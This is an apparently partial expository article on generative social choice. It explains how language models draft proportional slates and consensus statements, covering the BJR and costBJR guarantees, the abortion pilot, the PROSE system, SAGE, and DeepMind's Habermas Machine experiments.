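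Queries that cover 20 people are large enough in principle. The process could run a generative query for every group of 20 and use discriminative queries to pick the best result, but 100 people form more than 500 billion billion such groups. A cleverer search does not always avoid this problem. Fish and colleagues prove that when each query covers an eighth of the participants, a process with fewer than (2/k)·e^(n/12k) generative queries must fail on some profile, however many discriminative queries it uses.

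For 10,000 participants and ten statements, the formula gives about 3 × 10³⁵ queries. An example shows why the number is so large. Suppose the participants are split at random into five camps of about 2,000, each with a statement that only its members approve, and every group of 500 people also has a private statement. A query covers 1,250 people, about 250 from each camp, so a camp's statement usually satisfies about 250 of them, while a private statement can satisfy 500. The process finds a camp's statement only if it queries a group with more than 500 members of one camp, which is extraordinarily unlikely. Otherwise it chooses ten private statements, which together satisfy at most 5,000 people. Of the remaining 5,000 or more, at least 1,000 must belong to the same camp, and they are numerous enough to deserve a statement but don't get one they like.

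For 100 participants and ten statements, the same formula gives less than one query, so the result is an obstacle only for large groups. The profile is also contrived, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge. It has a statement tailored to every random collection of 500 people, and real opinions don't have that structure.

### Sampling when opinions have structure

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a concept from machine learning theory, makes this idea of structure precise. A set of d possible participants passes the test if, for every subset, some statement and threshold exist such that everyone in the subset rates the statement at or above the threshold and everyone else in the set rates it below. The VC dimension is the largest d for which some set passes, or infinite if there is no largest d.

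Suppose opinions lie on a line from left to right and people like statements close to their own position. A statement and a threshold pick out everyone within some interval. With two people, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. With three people, any interval that contains the outer two also contains the one in the middle, so the dimension is 2.

Fish and colleagues give an example in which opinions vary along three dimensions: socially conservative to liberal, fiscally conservative to liberal, and religious to secular. If a person's utility for a statement falls with their distance from it, the people whose utility meets a given threshold are those inside a sphere centered on the statement. Such spheres have VC dimension 4.

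When the VC dimension is finite, random sampling works. Process 2 draws a fresh random sample of participants in each round and runs the generative query only on those in the sample who are still unmatched. It then chooses whom to match from the full set using discriminative queries, which need only short prompts because each concerns one person. A low VC dimension ensures that, with high probability, the share of supporters in the sample is close to the share among all participants for every possible statement and threshold simultaneously.

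The process allows a margin for the remaining sampling error. With five statements, it seeks the text with the highest rating among 19% of the sample and then removes 18% of all participants, where Process 1 would use 20% for both. After five rounds, 10% of participants are left, too few to deserve a statement as a group. The process can assign them afterwards to even out the group sizes.

Theorem 6 of the paper states that Process 2 satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample size is of the order of

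k⁴ · (d + log(k/δ)).

The number of participants doesn't appear in this formula, so a country of 300 million needs no larger sample than a country of 3 million. The sample is still large. The proof uses 16·C·k⁴·(d + log(k/δ)) people, where C is a constant that Fish and colleagues leave unspecified. With five statements, the three-dimensional opinion space and a failure probability of one in a million, this comes to about 194,000 people even if C is 1. When the whole group is less than twice that size, the process includes everyone. This is a worst-case bound, so a much smaller sample might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that.

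The VC dimension is finite because there are only finitely many statements of limited length. If statements contain at most w words from a vocabulary of a million, it is at most about 20w. For 50-word statements, that bound is 1,000, which would increase the sample about fiftyfold. The sample size needed in practice depends on how much simpler real opinions are than the bound allows, and nobody has measured that.

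Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, prove a similar result for chatbots that answer divisive questions by consulting simulated members of the public. They represent each person and each response as a list of numbers, and assume that a person's utility for a response depends on how well the two lists align. Under this assumption, a random sample that grows only logarithmically with the population is enough for approximate representation. Their method chooses among the simulated people's answers instead of asking for an optimal new statement, because they consider a generative query, which takes many model calls, too slow for a chatbot that has to reply immediately.

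### Building the query from a real model

Fish and colleagues first tried implementing the generative query with a single prompt that listed all the participants and asked for a suitable statement. The results changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the participants. They hardly changed with r, although a statement for ten people should differ a lot from one for fifty. For large groups, the statements were "milquetoast", probably because the model wrote them to suit everyone.

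The final version generates several candidates from different subsets of the participants, predicts every remaining participant's rating of each candidate, and returns the one with the highest r-th rating. This substitutes for trying every possible group and takes less computation, since it tries only a few groups whose members seem likely to agree. One method of choosing a group picks a random participant and adds the people who, according to the discriminative query, agree most with that person's answers. Another, called k-means clustering, sorts all participants into groups with similar opinions.

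For each subset, the model must write a paragraph that all the listed people would agree with, and the prompt defines success by the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. The model first lists the common themes and the disagreements, counts how many people hold each view, and discusses what to include. It then writes in the first person, as an imaginary participant who holds exactly the shared opinions. The instructions forbid phrases such as "Opinions vary" because they would turn the statement into a report about the group.

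In an earlier version of the paper, Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 and a survey about chatbots to compare four ways of choosing which participants to write a statement for. In each of 50 runs, they drew 40 of the 100 participants at random and looked for the statement with the highest score. A statement's score was its 20th-highest predicted rating among those 40 participants, on a scale from 0 to 4. Statements written for one random participant often scored badly, and those written for five random participants or for all 40 did better but were still unreliable. Statements written for six like-minded participants always scored above 2.7, but this method did best in only about a third of the runs. Taking the best statement from all four methods usually gave a score above 3.2.

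This supports generating many candidates, but the participants never saw any of these statements. The scores are predictions from the same discriminative query that the real process would use to choose among candidates. If its predictions are too high for a certain kind of text, the process will tend to select that kind of text and the result will look like a success. The comparison also doesn't show how far the best candidate is from the ideal one, because the ideal one is unknown. Cost was another limit, since the 50 runs needed 8,000 discriminative queries, which cost about $500 in late 2023.

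The proof of BJR also holds if people write the candidates. Fish and colleagues suggest replacing each generative query with a phase in which participants and language models propose statements and the participants vote for a winner. That would make the process easier to trust but much slower.

### A pilot on chatbots and a pilot on abortion

The earlier version of the paper reports a pilot that Fish and colleagues ran in November 2023 with a grant from OpenAI. They asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, and Process 1 turned the answers into five statements. Then 100 new participants rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 participants to each statement to maximise the total rating. Of the 100, 75 said their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 chose "mostly".

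Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data, and the fifth was a demand for truthfulness. To check whether this repetition was a quirk of the model, the researchers read the original answers. They found that 72 of the 100 participants had raised privacy or user control, although the introductory material had mentioned neither. Four statements out of five is slightly more than 72% would justify, but many of the other participants had also given high ratings to an example statement about opting out.

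The current version replaces this pilot with one on abortion policy, which divides people much more clearly. In August 2024, Fish and colleagues recruited 110 people for each of two surveys. They discarded six responses from the first and seven from the second as careless or written by AI. From the rest, they selected 100 people per survey to match the US population by gender and 2020 presidential vote, though both samples were younger than the population.

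The slate from the first sample had three statements in favour of legal abortion as a woman's own choice and one in favour of making abortion illegal in most cases. The fifth opposed abortion as a form of birth control, accepted it after rape or incest or when the mother's life is in danger, and called for better education. These proportions seem about right. The researchers grouped the people in the first sample by which of the survey's five example statements they liked best. About 60 preferred one of the two that defended a woman's right to choose, 17 preferred restricting abortion to certain circumstances, 15 preferred making it illegal, and 8 preferred a limit after the first trimester. Those 8 got no statement of their own, but a group needs 20 people to be entitled to one.

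The second sample rated the finished slate, and the researchers again matched 20 people to each statement. Of the 100 participants, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven labels. Only one chose a label below "well".

For comparison, the same participants rated a slate that GPT-4o wrote from one long prompt containing all the survey answers from the first sample. Its mean rating was 5.15 out of 6, against 5.31 for the slate from Process 1, which is a small gain for such a complex method. GPT-4o's slate covered the range of opinion fairly evenly, with two statements for legal abortion, two for making it illegal (one of them with exceptions) and one for a time limit, whereas Process 1 gave more places to the more common view. However, GPT-4o was asked for five different beliefs that as many people as possible would agree with, with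 no mention of proportions. Explaining the goal in the prompt might have closed the gap.

### How far the ratings rule out a violation of BJR

BJR covers every possible text, but the participants rated only a few. High ratings can still rule out many violations without further questions. In the abortion pilot, a violation would require 20 people who all rated their own statement below some threshold and would all rate another text at or above it. Only 16 people rated their statement below 5, so no text could produce a violation with a threshold of 5 or less.

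That leaves a threshold of 6. With a mean of 5.31, between 34 and 51 people must have rated their statement below 6. If 20 of them would all rate some text 6, this matching fails. Fish and colleagues looked for groups with such a shared objection, and the largest had 5 members for their own slate and 9 for GPT-4o's. Both are well short of 20, so even GPT-4o's slate, which no theorem supports, showed no violation, though a search like this cannot cover texts that nobody has thought of.

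The chatbot pilot left less room for a violation, because only 25 people gave less than the top rating and a violation would require 20 of them to agree on something better. But its five-label scale was coarser, and people who chose "perfectly" might have made finer distinctions given more options.

Process 1 guarantees BJR for the participants whose answers it used, but a new sample of people rated the finished slate. Their ratings test whether the slate fits the wider population, which is arguably more useful, but good ratings don't prove that the process treated every group in the first sample correctly. They also can't show which part of the process produced the result. Most people's views on abortion fall into a few familiar positions, and a model could probably have written decent statements for each of them without reading any answers. A pilot on an unfamiliar local question, with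 several slates from repeated runs, would be a harder test.

### Near-copies on the slate

Three of the five abortion statements express almost the same view, and participants rated them similarly. Under BJR, proportionality produces this repetition because about 60% of the participants held that view and each statement can represent only 20%. The repetition helps readers see how opinion divides, but it leaves two fewer places for showing the range of opinion.

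Hafid and colleagues looked for a compromise, using existing opinions rather than machine-written ones. Their data came from Remesh discussions about the right to protest, where each participant had written an opinion and voted on a few others. An algorithm had filled in the missing votes. They compared rules by how many people approved none of the chosen opinions. On the two most controversial questions, choosing the opinions with the most approvals did no better than choosing at random. A greedy approximation of BJR left far fewer people unrepresented when the slate was small, and a version adjusted to avoid near-copies where possible did best with two or three opinions. With somewhat larger slates, a rule that ignored proportionality and spread its choices across the range of opinions sometimes left fewer people unrepresented than BJR did.

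## Guarantees when the model's answers are wrong and space is limited

Three of the five abortion statements were near-copies because each statement could represent only a fifth of the participants. In their 2025 extension of *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer and colleagues limited the total number of words instead of the number of statements, so a large group could have one long statement in place of three similar ones. They also replaced the perfect oracle with a model whose answers may be wrong by a limited amount, and proved how much of the guarantee still holds.

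### Paying for statements in words

Let B be the total number of words allowed and c(α) the length of statement α in words. Each of the n participants controls an equal share, B/n words. With 100 participants and 200 words, each controls two words, so a 30-word statement needs 15 supporters. Nobody has to fix the number of statements in advance.

When participants are matched to statements, a statement α of length c(α) represents c(α)·n/B participants, rounded up or down, where n is the number of participants and B is the maximum total length of the slate. A group can object to the slate only if its share of the participants is at least as large as the share of B that its preferred statement would use. Boehmer and colleagues call this version of BJR costBJR.

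The matching matters even when everyone likes something on the slate. Suppose nine of ten participants hold one opinion, the tenth holds the opposite one, and the limit is 100 words. A slate with one ten-word statement for each opinion gives all ten people a statement they fully agree with, but a reader would think opinion was evenly split. Under costBJR, a ten-word statement can represent only one person, so this slate leaves eight people unrepresented. A slate satisfies the axiom here only if the majority's statements take up 90 of the 100 words.

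Boehmer and colleagues also prove that costBJR implies a form of extended justified representation if the utility of two joined statements is the sum of their separate utilities. That assumption fits poorly with their experiments, where the utility scale stops at 6.

### Four ways for an answer to be wrong

The discriminative query has one error parameter, β. Its answer is always within β of the participant's true utility. If β is 1 and Ana would rate a statement 4, the query may return anything from 3 to 5.

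The generative query takes a different form here. Given a group S, a utility level ℓ and a word limit x, it returns the statement of at most x words that the most people in S rate at ℓ or higher. Three parameters describe how far a real answer may fall short:

- γ, between 0 and 1, concerns the number of supporters. The statement has at least a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would have.
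- δ concerns their enthusiasm. The supporters may rate the statement up to δ below the level requested.
- μ, between 0 and 1, concerns length. The "best one" means the best among statements of up to μx words, rounded up. Boehmer and colleagues added this parameter because GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed, which suggested that it was effectively searching among shorter texts.

Suppose the query sets a limit of 40 words and a level of 5, with γ = 0.8, δ = 1 and μ = 0.75. If 20 people would rate the best 30-word statement 5 or higher, then at least 16 people must rate the model's statement 4 or higher. The model may still miss a much better 40-word statement. A perfect model has β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1.

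The axiom needs some slack to match. A slate satisfies (b, d)-costBJR if there is a balanced matching ω for which no group S, statement α and threshold θ meet all of these conditions:

- |S| ≥ d · ⌈c(α)·n/B⌉
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ − b for every i in S

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. An objection now counts only if the group is d times the normal size and every member's own statement falls more than b points short of θ. For the 30-word statement above, d = 1.5 raises the number of people needed from 15 to 23. When b = 0 and d = 1, the guarantee is exact costBJR.

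### The algorithm

The process starts by looking for statements that people would love and gradually lowers its standards:

1. Start with an empty slate, all participants unmatched, and the required level ℓ at the top of the scale.
2. Take a word limit that fits the remaining budget. Run the generative query on the unmatched participants at level ℓ and at every higher level.
3. Run the discriminative query on each statement returned and count the unmatched participants with a predicted utility of at least ℓ. Keep the statement with the most such supporters.
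4. If the supporters can pay for the statement, add it to the slate. Match it to just enough of them to cover its cost, starting with the highest predicted utilities, and remove them. Then try the same word limit again. If the supporters cannot pay, go on to the next word limit.
5. When no word limit works any more, lower ℓ by one and return to step 2, until everyone has a statement.

At the lowest level, everybody counts as a supporter of any statement, so nobody remains unmatched.

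Asking at higher levels in step 2 helps when the discriminative answers are wrong. If the model's only errors are in the number of supporters (γ), a faster version that asks only at level ℓ and tries fewer word limits is enough. But suppose the discriminative answers are all one point too low. At level 5, the model writes a statement that 20 people would rate 5, but the predicted ratings are all 4, so the statement fails. At level 4, the faster version may receive a different statement that people would rate 4, which fails because the predicted ratings are 3. This can continue down to the bottom of the scale and produce a slate that nobody likes. The full version asks for a level-5 statement again when ℓ is 4, and its 20 supporters now count because their predicted ratings are 4.

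### How much of the guarantee survives

Boehmer and colleagues prove that the full version satisfies

(2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-costBJR,

and it does so without knowing how large the errors are. A point of δ costs a group one point of utility, while a point of β costs two. Errors in support or length make the group needed for an objection larger. At γ = 0.8 and μ = 1 it must be 25% larger, and if both are 0.8, about 56% larger.

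The factor of two comes from the two places where the process relies on predictions. Suppose some text gives every member of a large enough group a utility of at least θ. Once ℓ has fallen to θ − β − δ, the process still queries the model for statements at level θ. The model returns one that gives enough people a true utility of at least θ − δ. Their predicted utilities may be β lower but are at least θ − β − δ, so the statement passes. Some member of the group must therefore have a statement by this point. That member's predicted utility is at least θ − β − δ, but the prediction may be β too high, so the true utility is only guaranteed to be at least θ − 2β − δ.

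On a scale from 1 to 6, the guarantee weakens quickly as β and δ grow. If both are 1 and every member of a group could have had a 6, the theorem guarantees only that at least one of them gets a 3 or higher. If β is 2 and δ is 1, it guarantees nothing, because ratings can differ by at most 5.

Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can give a better utility guarantee, with b below 2β + δ, even when all statements have the same length. In their proof, a group that deserves a statement is hidden among the other participants. The discriminative query gives the same answer for every person and every statement the model returns, so the process cannot detect that it is leaving the group out.

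The bound on group size is almost as tight. For a slate of m statements, no process can guarantee

d = (1/μ) · m/(mγ + 1),

which approaches 1/(γμ) as m grows. With γ = 0.5, μ = 1 and 14 statements, 1.75 is out of reach and the algorithm achieves 2. If all statements cost the same and γ and μ are known, a variant closes this gap by accepting statements with slightly less support. For 100 participants, five statements and the same γ and μ, it would require 15 supporters per statement instead of 20.

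These are worst cases, so Boehmer and colleagues also ran simulations. Each of 60 artificial participants had random positions on five issues, and a statement's cost was the number of issues it covered. With exact answers, none of 100 slates violated exact costBJR. With β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, the full version violated it in 45 runs and the faster one in 65. The full version's average utility still fell only from 4.49 to 4.26. Nearly all slates violated exact costBJR when the errors were twice as large. The violations were much smaller than the theorem allows.

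In these simulations, fairly small mistakes by the language model broke the exact proportionality axiom almost half the time. HPI's *Oral presentation at ICML '25*, a plain-language summary from Boehmer's institute in Germany, says the slate stays proportional "even if the language model makes small mistakes", but this is true only of approximate proportionality.

### A mistake that only one person pays for

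The earlier example has six participants. P1, P2 and P3 rate statement A at 5 or 6. P4, P5 and P6 rate B at 5, 6 and 3, and everyone rates C at 4. There is room for two statements of equal length, so each needs three supporters. If all answers are correct, A passes at level 5, B has only two supporters at that level, and C passes at level 4.

Suppose both queries treat P6's rating of B as 5 instead of 3. B then appears to have three supporters at level 5, so the slate becomes A and B. Process 1, the original procedure, makes the same choice. P6 gets a statement they rate 3, although the correct slate would have given them one they rate 4.

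This slate still satisfies exact BJR. An objection needs three people, and only P6 would be better off with C. P4 and P5 gained from the mistake, by one and two points. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker, since an error of two points in β allows a loss of four. But neither the theorem nor the axiom protects P6. BJR protects groups large enough to deserve a statement, so someone whose views the model regularly misreads can lose out every time without causing a violation, as long as the errors don't affect a whole group in the same way.

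### PROSE: drug reviews and a city's suggestions

Boehmer and colleagues' implementation of the process, the Proportional Slate Engine (PROSE), uses GPT-4o. It needs only a word limit and some text from each participant, not the long survey used in the abortion pilot. To write a statement, PROSE looks for people with similar opinions and prompts GPT-4o for a single stance that reflects them all. It measures similarity with both an ordinary text embedding and predicted ratings of 50 short opinions. Blair and colleagues found that ordinary embeddings often reflect wording instead of stance, which makes them a risky choice. However, a badly chosen group mostly wastes a query, because the discriminative query must still find enough supporters for the resulting statement.

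For the drug reviews, PROSE tries only 17 word limits. The theorem requires trying all 160, so its guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

Three of the four datasets contain online drug reviews, each with 80 reviewers and a limit of 160 words. Two cover a birth control pill and one covers an obesity drug. The reviewers had rated the drugs from 1 to 10, but PROSE received only the text. The researchers picked reviews to spread the ratings evenly or, in the "imbalanced" set, to concentrate them at the extremes and the middle. In the original obesity data, more than 70% of people gave a 9 or 10, which would have made the task too easy. The fourth dataset has 41 people from the Bowling Green discussion on Polis and a limit of 164 words. The researchers chose these people by hand so that their suggestions overlapped.

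They compared PROSE with four simpler methods:

- Topic only: GPT-4o writes a proportional slate from the topic and the word limit, without any participant's text.
- Single prompt: GPT-4o does the same with all the texts in the prompt.
- Clustering: an algorithm groups people by their embeddings, and GPT-4o writes one statement per group, with a length in proportion to its size.
- Five statements: PROSE selects five statements of unlimited length, each representing a fifth of the people, as in the original *Generative Social Choice*.

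The table shows the mean utility of people's own statements on a scale from 1 to 6, and then the share of rival statements that gave some group a valid objection under costBJR. The rivals were 100 statements per dataset that PROSE wrote during its run.

| Method | Birth control, balanced | Birth control, imbalanced | Obesity | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 / 19% | 3.87 / 14% | 3.39 / 10% | 3.54 / 5% |
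| Five statements | 3.05 / 31% | 3.11 / 34% | 3.20 / 20% | 2.76 / 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14 / 30% | 3.28 / 23% | 3.02 / 17% | 2.79 / 37% |
| Single prompt | 2.76 / 65% | 3.10 / 36% | 2.75 / 39% | 3.06 / 13% |
| Topic only | 2.58 / 68% | 2.77 / 41% | 3.15 / 19% | 2.54 / 32% |

PROSE did best on both measures in every dataset, and 14 of the 16 differences in mean utility were statistically significant at the 5% level. The two exceptions were in the obesity data, where a model that had read no reviews came within a quarter of a point of PROSE. The five-statement slates scored lower even though they were two to three times as long. PROSE also did better for people with low scores, with a 25th percentile of about 3, compared with 2.0 to 2.8 for the other methods.

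A score of 3 means that a statement covers most of what a person said, with some omissions or contradictions, which is respectable when the space limit allows only two words per reviewer. But a single valid objection violates the axiom, and PROSE's matching left at least five in every dataset. The choice of rival statements may also have favoured PROSE, because it had already evaluated them and not selected them. The matching method put PROSE at a disadvantage, however, because the researchers used the evaluation scores themselves to match people only to the two prompt-only slates. Doing the same for PROSE would typically have raised its mean score by about 15%.

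The word budget did not prevent repetition. PROSE's slate for the balanced birth control data has 14 statements. Two differ only in whether the side effects "settle down" or "subside", and the last is the single word "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues trace the repetition to the falling utility level. A long statement for a large group often just misses the support it needs at a high level. PROSE then adds a shorter statement for a few members of that group and removes its supporters. When the level drops, too few supporters remain for the long statement to be added.

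### GPT-4o as its own examiner

No participant rated any of these slates. GPT-4o wrote the statements, predicted who would like them and scored the results. Boehmer and colleagues used a separate scoring prompt that made the model list what a statement omitted or contradicted before rating it. Scoring with PROSE's own predictions would have favoured PROSE, because it tries to maximise them.

To check both prompts, they used real votes from 51 people in the full Bowling Green data. For each person, they compared the average score of five comments the person had voted for with that of five they had voted against. Both prompts gave the comments people had voted for the higher average for 84% of people. This is an easier test than predicting single ratings, because averaging five scores cancels much of the error.

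The size of the gap between the two averages correlated at only 0.13 across the two prompts. Boehmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the evaluation is fairly independent of PROSE. It could also mean that at least one prompt is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer one comment to another, because two accurate measures of the same thing should agree. The mistakes also do not look entirely independent. Each prompt got the order wrong for eight people, and both got it wrong for four of the same people, when chance would predict about one. These numbers are small, but a bias that both prompts share, such as favoring GPT-4o's own phrasing, would raise PROSE's score without helping anybody.

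### Can anyone measure the errors?

The theorem requires limits on error that hold for every answer, which an average error doesn't provide. In the abortion survey, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 on average, so β, which is set by the worst prediction, was at least that large. The test also used statements written in advance, whereas a slate tends to contain statements that the model overrates. Participants could reveal this overrating by rating the new statements, but that would take more of their time.

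The generative errors are harder to measure, because γ and δ compare the model's statement with the best possible one, which nobody knows. Comparing the model's statements with human-written ones can give only a lower bound on these errors, while the theorem needs an upper bound. Fish and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of four from the abortion survey and compared GPT-4o's statements with those the four people had written themselves. They scored each statement by its lowest predicted rating in the group. The best of four machine-written statements beat all four human ones in 79% of groups, so in the other 21% a participant had written something at least as good.

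More than one pair of parameters can also describe the same shortfall. Suppose the best statement would get a 5 from 20 people, and the model's statement gets a 5 from 15 of them and a 4 from the rest. The shortfall could be γ = 0.75 with δ = 0, or γ = 1 with δ = 1. The guarantee holds in both forms, and a group may prefer one or the other. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* avoids relying on the unknown optimum by using random draws, but its guarantee covers a single common statement, not a slate.

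In a July 2025 talk, Boehmer and colleagues argued that trusting the queries is enough to trust the whole process. The theorem supports that step, but no measurement so far can establish that the queries are trustworthy. Testing the finished slate is more practical. If participants rate it alongside rival statements, anyone can use those ratings, instead of the model's predictions, to calculate the smallest b and d at which none of those rivals supports an objection.

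### Choosing whom to simulate

A PROSE run took between 31 and 65 minutes and used between 9.6 and 25.4 million GPT-4o input tokens. That is fine for a public consultation, but a chatbot has to answer in seconds. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (2026), Smitha Milli and colleagues propose that chatbots consult a population on questions about what people ought to do, so that users see a range of views instead of being steered towards one. In their method, simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), the chatbot picks a relevant population, asks simulated members for their judgments, combines the answers and shows the user whom it consulted.

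Kraiczy and colleagues work on the selection step, for example choosing 10 of 1,000 simulated people. With n people and k places, their axiom applies to any group of at least ℓ·n/k people. If all its members would rate some unselected answer at t or higher, at least ℓ of the selected answers must each get t or more from some member. Unlike BJR, this axiom doesn't match people to answers, and it considers only answers that the simulated people would give, not every possible text.

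Their selection rule resembles the budgeted process above. Everyone starts with one unit to spend, and each answer costs n/k units, or 100 in this example. The rule lowers the required rating until the supporters of some answer can afford it. They pay for it, and the rule continues until it has chosen k answers. Kraiczy and colleagues also found a much faster way to compute the rule. For 1,000 people and ten places, their method takes about 10⁷ steps, compared with an earlier published bound on the order of 10¹⁴.

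Applied directly, the rule would still need a language model to generate 1,000 answers, of which it would keep only ten. Kraiczy and colleagues therefore train a lightweight model to predict where each person's answer would lie in an embedding space. The rule uses these predicted positions to choose ten people, and the language model generates answers only for them.

Two errors weaken the guarantee, and both are angles in the embedding space. The fidelity gap f is the largest angle between what a real person would most want to hear and what their simulation writes. The prediction error e is the largest angle between a simulation's actual answer and its predicted position. If a group agrees on an unselected answer to within an angle φ, the selected answers that the group is entitled to lie within

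φ + 2f + 4e

of some member. With φ = 10°, f = 10° and e = 5°, this is 50°. A rating here is the cosine of the angle, so the guaranteed rating falls from 0.98 to 0.64.

The 1,000 simulated people may themselves stand for a far larger population. To represent N people, it is enough to draw a random sample of

ln(2kN/p) / (2ε²),

where p is the chance of failure and ε is the extra share of the population that a group needs. For 8 billion people, ten answers, p = 5% and ε = 3 percentage points, this gives about 16,000. (Kraiczy and colleagues put it at roughly 9,000, which matches a margin of 4 points.) A group then needs 13% of the population to be sure of one answer in ten, and the angle in the guarantee can be four times as large even with perfect simulations.

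As with PROSE, researchers can measure only some of the error. They can find e by running every simulation once and comparing the answers with the predictions. The fidelity gap depends on what real people want, so their experiments set it to zero and test only whether the selected answers represent the other simulations.

One experiment simulated 310 participants in a Remesh discussion of the 2024 US campus protests, and the other used thousands of Reddit users who judge strangers' personal conflicts. For every slate size from three to ten, the method satisfied the axiom on more questions than random selection or k-means clustering did. All three did worse as the slate grew, probably because smaller groups are then entitled to representation and a prediction error can more easily cause them to be missed. The embedding adds further uncertainty because it is the retrained model from Blair and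 colleagues, which put the statement a person preferred closer in only about 69% of comparisons from real discussions.

One question asked whether pension fund managers should be allowed to weigh ethical or political factors. About 80% of the simulated people leaned towards yes. With four places on the slate, a group needs 25% of the people to be entitled to one, so the opponents were not entitled to any. K-means and random selection included opponents anyway and left too few places for the majority, which violated the axiom. A user who wanted to understand the disagreement might still have learned more from those slates.

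## Writing one consensus statement for a whole group

A slate can include opposing views, but a contract, a party platform or a joint declaration has to be a single text. For these, the aim is to write a consensus statement, which is wording that the whole group can accept.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system for writing consensus statements, built at DeepMind. The system used a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Given the opinions of three to five people on a question such as whether to lower speed limits, the model wrote 16 candidate statements, and a second model predicted how much each person would agree with each one. A welfare function combined the predictions for each candidate into one score, such as the group's average agreement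 or the agreement of its least satisfied member, and the system chose the candidate with the highest score.

More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the fine-tuned model's statements to those of models that were only prompted. To check that the fine-tuned model wasn't just writing statements most people would like, Bakker and colleagues sometimes left out one or two of a group's five opinions without telling anyone. People whose opinion was left out agreed less with the statement, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

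The choice of welfare function did not reliably change the ratings, even those of the least satisfied member. Picking the best of 16 candidates raised agreement much less than fine-tuning did. Perhaps the candidates were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

### The Habermas Machine

Two years later, much of the same team replaced the welfare score with an election. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. One question takes a group of about five people 15 minutes:

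1. Each participant privately writes 10 to 200 words giving their position and reasons.
2. A fine-tuned Chinchilla model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller reward model scores every candidate for every participant, based on that participant's opinion. Sorting the scores gives each person's predicted ranking.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects one statement. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to give the group several statements to compare.
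5. Participants rate and rank these statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their real rankings.
6. Each participant privately criticises the winner. The machine writes revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the group ranks those too.
7. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The procedure therefore contains two kinds of election, one simulated and one real. A bad prediction in the simulated election can remove a good candidate statement before anyone sees it, but people's own rankings decide among the statements they do see.

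In a later paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the designers explain that adding up predicted agreement assumes the strength of one person's preference can be weighed against another's, and that it rewards people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid the first problem and limit the second. The Schulze method also suits machine-written candidate statements because it satisfies independence of clones. If ten of the 16 candidates are near-copies, they don't split the vote.

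The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings, which the researchers broke down into pairs. If r(x) is the score for statement x, the model assumes that the participant prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

Two statements with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring statement's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The same reward model is used for all participants because it takes each person's opinion as part of its input. It therefore needs no training data from a new participant.

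When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. In the 2022 system, by contrast, fine-tuning the model that wrote the statements had the larger effect.

### Comparison with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them recruited through an online platform in 2023. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants then saw one statement from the human mediator and one from the machine, with no round of critiques.

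Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead, and the mediators were amateurs, not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine had a clearer advantage in speed, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

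Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people chose the statement revised using their critiques over the first winner 64% to 68% of the time. The effort of writing critiques might have made them favor the revised statement, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a machine that had not received them. Participants still preferred the statements that used their critiques.

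In 2024, the fine-tuned system, built on the 2022 model Chinchilla, did better than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model. The designers attribute this mainly to training the reward model on human rankings. Current models write much better than Chinchilla, but better writing does not replace that training.

### How opinions changed

Before and after the discussions, participants said how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20. Group agreement rose by about 8 points on average, roughly the effect of one person in a group changing sides on every fifth question. In the first set of groups, the share with everyone on the same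 side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Just reading other people's opinions did not have this effect. In a separate experiment, 372 participants rated each other's opinions instead of machine-written statements, and group agreement stayed the same. These participants also skipped the critiques, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a group statement from that of an extra round of writing. However, opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, and those rounds had no critiques either, which suggests that the statement itself matters. If so, the effect comes from good mediation, whether by a person or a machine.

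A final experiment used a more representative sample. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. In three weekly sessions, they discussed nine questions in small groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found weaker evidence of shifts towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero, and views on Brexit did not change.

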